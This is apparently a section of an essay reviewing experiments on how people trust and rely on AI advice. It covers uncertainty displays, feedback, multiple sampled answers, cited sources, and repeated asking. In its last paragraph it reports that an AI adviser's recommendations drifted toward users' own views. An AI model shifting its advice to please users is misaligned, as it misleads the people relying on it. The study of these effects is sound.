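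People also give too much weight to how certain an AI appears. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions depended more on whether the AI showed high certainty than on whether its advice was correct. Both effects were small, a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict did not change people's confidence.

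*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared the effects of showing people an AI's uncertainty about single tokens, relations within an answer, and the output as a whole. Information about tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting its errors. Information about relations or the whole output lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People shown information about relations also clicked fewer links and searched the web less, and they may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

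### Learning from feedback

A regular user might learn from experience how far to trust a model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. One assistant always argued for the right answer, one always argued for the wrong answer, and one argued for the right answer half the time.

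When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People relied heavily on every assistant at first and became more cautious only when they saw that it had been wrong, but they did not become more trusting as a good assistant kept giving correct answers.

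This is good evidence that feedback helps people tell advisers apart, but a variable model is harder to judge. The same model gives right and wrong answers, sometimes to the same question, so a user can't rely on its overall reputation to decide which run to trust. In the first experiment, which included feedback, the assistant that was right half the time was difficult to distinguish from the other two. Only one of four comparisons between it and the others was statistically significant.

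Five cases are also too few to learn much about a fairly good model. A model that is right in 80% of runs will give five right answers in a row 33% of the time, and a user who has seen only those five can't tell it from a perfect one. In medicine and finance, useful feedback may take years to arrive or never come. If the ulcer patient restarts her blood thinner and bleeds again, her doctor still won't know whether waiting would have led to a stroke.

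### Showing several answers

In an online experiment, 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which the researchers counted as correct, or Germany. Participants gave their own answer first, then read the passages, answered three comprehension questions and rated how capable the AI was.

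When passages contradicted each other, participants rated the AI as less capable, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Their comprehension scores were about 0.13 standard deviations higher after adjustment for the number of correct passages and other factors, but similar without that adjustment. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three, perhaps because people who saw three skimmed them or accepted the majority answer. Some participants misunderstood sampling and thought that conflicting information had confused the AI.

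The experiment also counted how many people gave up their first answer when the passages, or most of them, supported the other country. These counts, combined here across conditions, show how far people distinguished right advice from wrong:

| What participants read | Gave up a wrong answer for the AI's right one | Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
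| Three passages, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people more willing to keep their own answer, and by the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice was zero when the passages agreed and two points when they were split. The groups were small and the experiment used a single question, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

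Showing disagreement could still be useful despite this result. The researchers created as many all-right sets of passages as all-wrong ones, so agreement carried no information about correctness. If a real model's runs agree more often when they are right, the same behavior would help, because people would almost always follow unanimous answers and would follow split ones less often. That would move them toward the third row of the doctor's table. If a model repeats its mistakes in every run, people who behave this way would follow its wrong answers almost every time.

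Swoopes and colleagues showed each of 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, one question with a single GPT-4 answer, with ten answers, and with ten answers whose similarities were highlighted. Ratings of trust, workload and how humanlike the model seemed did not differ significantly between the three versions. With so few participants, the study could have missed small or moderate effects, and it did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

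The interviews suggest why average trust might stay the same. Some people trusted the model less when its answers conflicted, but one thought the differences showed how much it knew, and another found variation humanlike. When the main answer stayed the same, one participant inferred that the model was drawing on a reliable source. Another said they "wouldn't even check Google" after getting the same answer repeatedly.

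One of the questions shows why counting answers is risky. Keira is the oldest in her family and has brothers, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has brothers, and Olive has a sister. The question is who has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers in one set began by naming Keira. A participant who counted them would have chosen the wrong person with some confidence. Reading the reasoning would have helped more, because two of those eight answers went on to state that Clarissa has an elder brother.

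Advice from several models raises a similar issue. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines whether a panel of AIs improves decisions by adding information or makes them worse through pressure to conform. Both could happen at once, since a person may give up a correct answer more easily when four models agree on a different one than when a single model disagrees.

A service could also replace the ten texts with a short statement, such as "8 of 10 runs recommended restarting". This would take far less effort to read, but no experiment appears to have tested how people respond to it. Readers might mistake the count for the chance that the recommendation is right. Trust ratings wouldn't reveal this mistake, so a useful test would compare how often people accept right and wrong recommendations with and without the count.

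### Contradictions inside one answer

A single answer can also contradict itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

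Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One, from Theta, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones.

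That is a large drop, but none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them more suspicious of all answers. The contradictions also occurred naturally, on just three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

A careful reader can spot a contradiction inside one answer, but someone with only one run can't see that another run would have disagreed. A contradiction inside an answer can also give the reader enough information to correct the error, since 213 million is about half of 430 million. Two runs can each be coherent and still recommend opposite things, as the legal answers about commercial speech did. A reader who sees both learns that the model is unsure, but not which answer to prefer.

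The same experiment provides unusually clear evidence on discrimination, because it recorded agreement with both right and wrong answers.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Gap | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% |
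| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources barely changed how often people agreed overall (72.7% without them and 70.8% with them) but moved their agreement toward the right answers. Measuring only average reliance would have hidden this improvement.

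Confidence ratings would also have been misleading, because adding sources made participants more confident in their answers whether Theta was right or wrong. The benefit in accuracy was modest. Someone who accepted everything Theta wrote would have scored 50%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and those who did still agreed with 63% of the wrong answers.

### Ratings of trust and actual decisions

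Other experiments also suggest that stated trust is a poor guide to behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links an AI's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. Among 26 participants, the interface significantly lowered trust in language models but did not significantly change how much people relied on the model's output. Some participants were short of time and edited little, so they may have noticed problems without acting on them.

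In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. Yet their donations did not differ whether they were advised by an AI, a person or nobody. The AI and human advisers suggested nearly identical amounts on average, which may explain why the type of adviser made no difference. Neither experiment shows whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

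People can also rely on advice too little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyzed ten datasets in which people made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Out of every 100 decisions, people initially disagreed with the AI in about 33, and the AI was right in 21 of those. They adopted its answer in only 34% of those 21 cases, so they corrected about 7 mistakes and left 14 uncorrected.

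This seems to conflict with the 82% agreement that Steyvers and colleagues observed, but their participants saw the model's answer before choosing their own, and people who have already committed to an answer may defend it. Persuasion also matters. Jones and colleagues asked for people's answers first too, and found that conversations with an AI changed many more minds than a bare statement of its answer.

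A method that doesn't ask anyone to change their mind worked better. One person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person, deciding independently, breaks the tie. This kept more of the AI's correct answers but was no better at rejecting its wrong ones. A hospital could use the same rule when a doctor and a model disagree, as long as the second doctor decides before hearing either opinion.

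### Asking again until the wanted answer appears

Users can also decide how many runs they see. An answer that a model gives in a share p of its runs appears at least once in n tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Tries | An answer given in 20% of runs | An answer given in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |

Suppose a patient wants to delay his blood thinner and keeps opening new chats until a model agrees. If "wait" appears in 20% of runs, he will need five tries on average. He may sincerely feel that the earlier answers rested on a misunderstanding and that the last one is right. One participant in the study by Swoopes and colleagues trusted ten answers more than one for a related reason: "I can always find some information that I really approve of."

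Selecting an answer this way removes most of its value as evidence. Suppose that waiting and restarting are equally likely to be right, and that the model recommends the right option in 80% of runs, independently. If the patient asks once and the model says "wait", there is an 80% chance that waiting is right. If he asks up to five times until it says "wait", and shows his doctor only that answer, the chance falls to 60%, because he had a 67% chance of getting that answer even if waiting were wrong.

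If he shows her all five answers, and only the last recommends waiting, the chance that waiting is right is about 1.5%. Together, the five answers are strong evidence against waiting, even though he was pleased to find the last one. Real runs can share the same mistake, so the true chance would be higher, but the doctor still needs to know how many times he asked.

Asking again is still a sensible check if the user decides the number of tries in advance and counts every answer. But a user who accepts welcome answers at once and double-checks only unwelcome ones can unintentionally bias the result, as can an overseer who reruns only failed evaluations. If everyone who hears "restart" asks once more and accepts the second answer, the share who end up with "wait" rises from 20% to 36%.

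It is unclear how often people adjust their reliance in everyday use, but two results from Kim and colleagues suggest when they might. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then returned to the same questions and tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In two of those cases, ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT repeated itself.

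In the main experiment, participants could write a follow-up question, although they knew they would get no reply. They wanted to ask one after 65% of the wrong answers without an explanation or sources, but after only 26% of those with both. People may therefore be least likely to ask again when a wrong answer looks well supported. These follow-up questions show when people feel dissatisfied, but not how often they open a new chat to get a different answer.

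Users can also get the answer they want by telling the model what they hope to hear, without repeating the question. In the donation experiment, the AI's recommendations moved closer to the user's views during the conversation, and participants rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative. A doctor whose patient brings her a chatbot's advice should therefore ask to see the prompt as well as the other answers.
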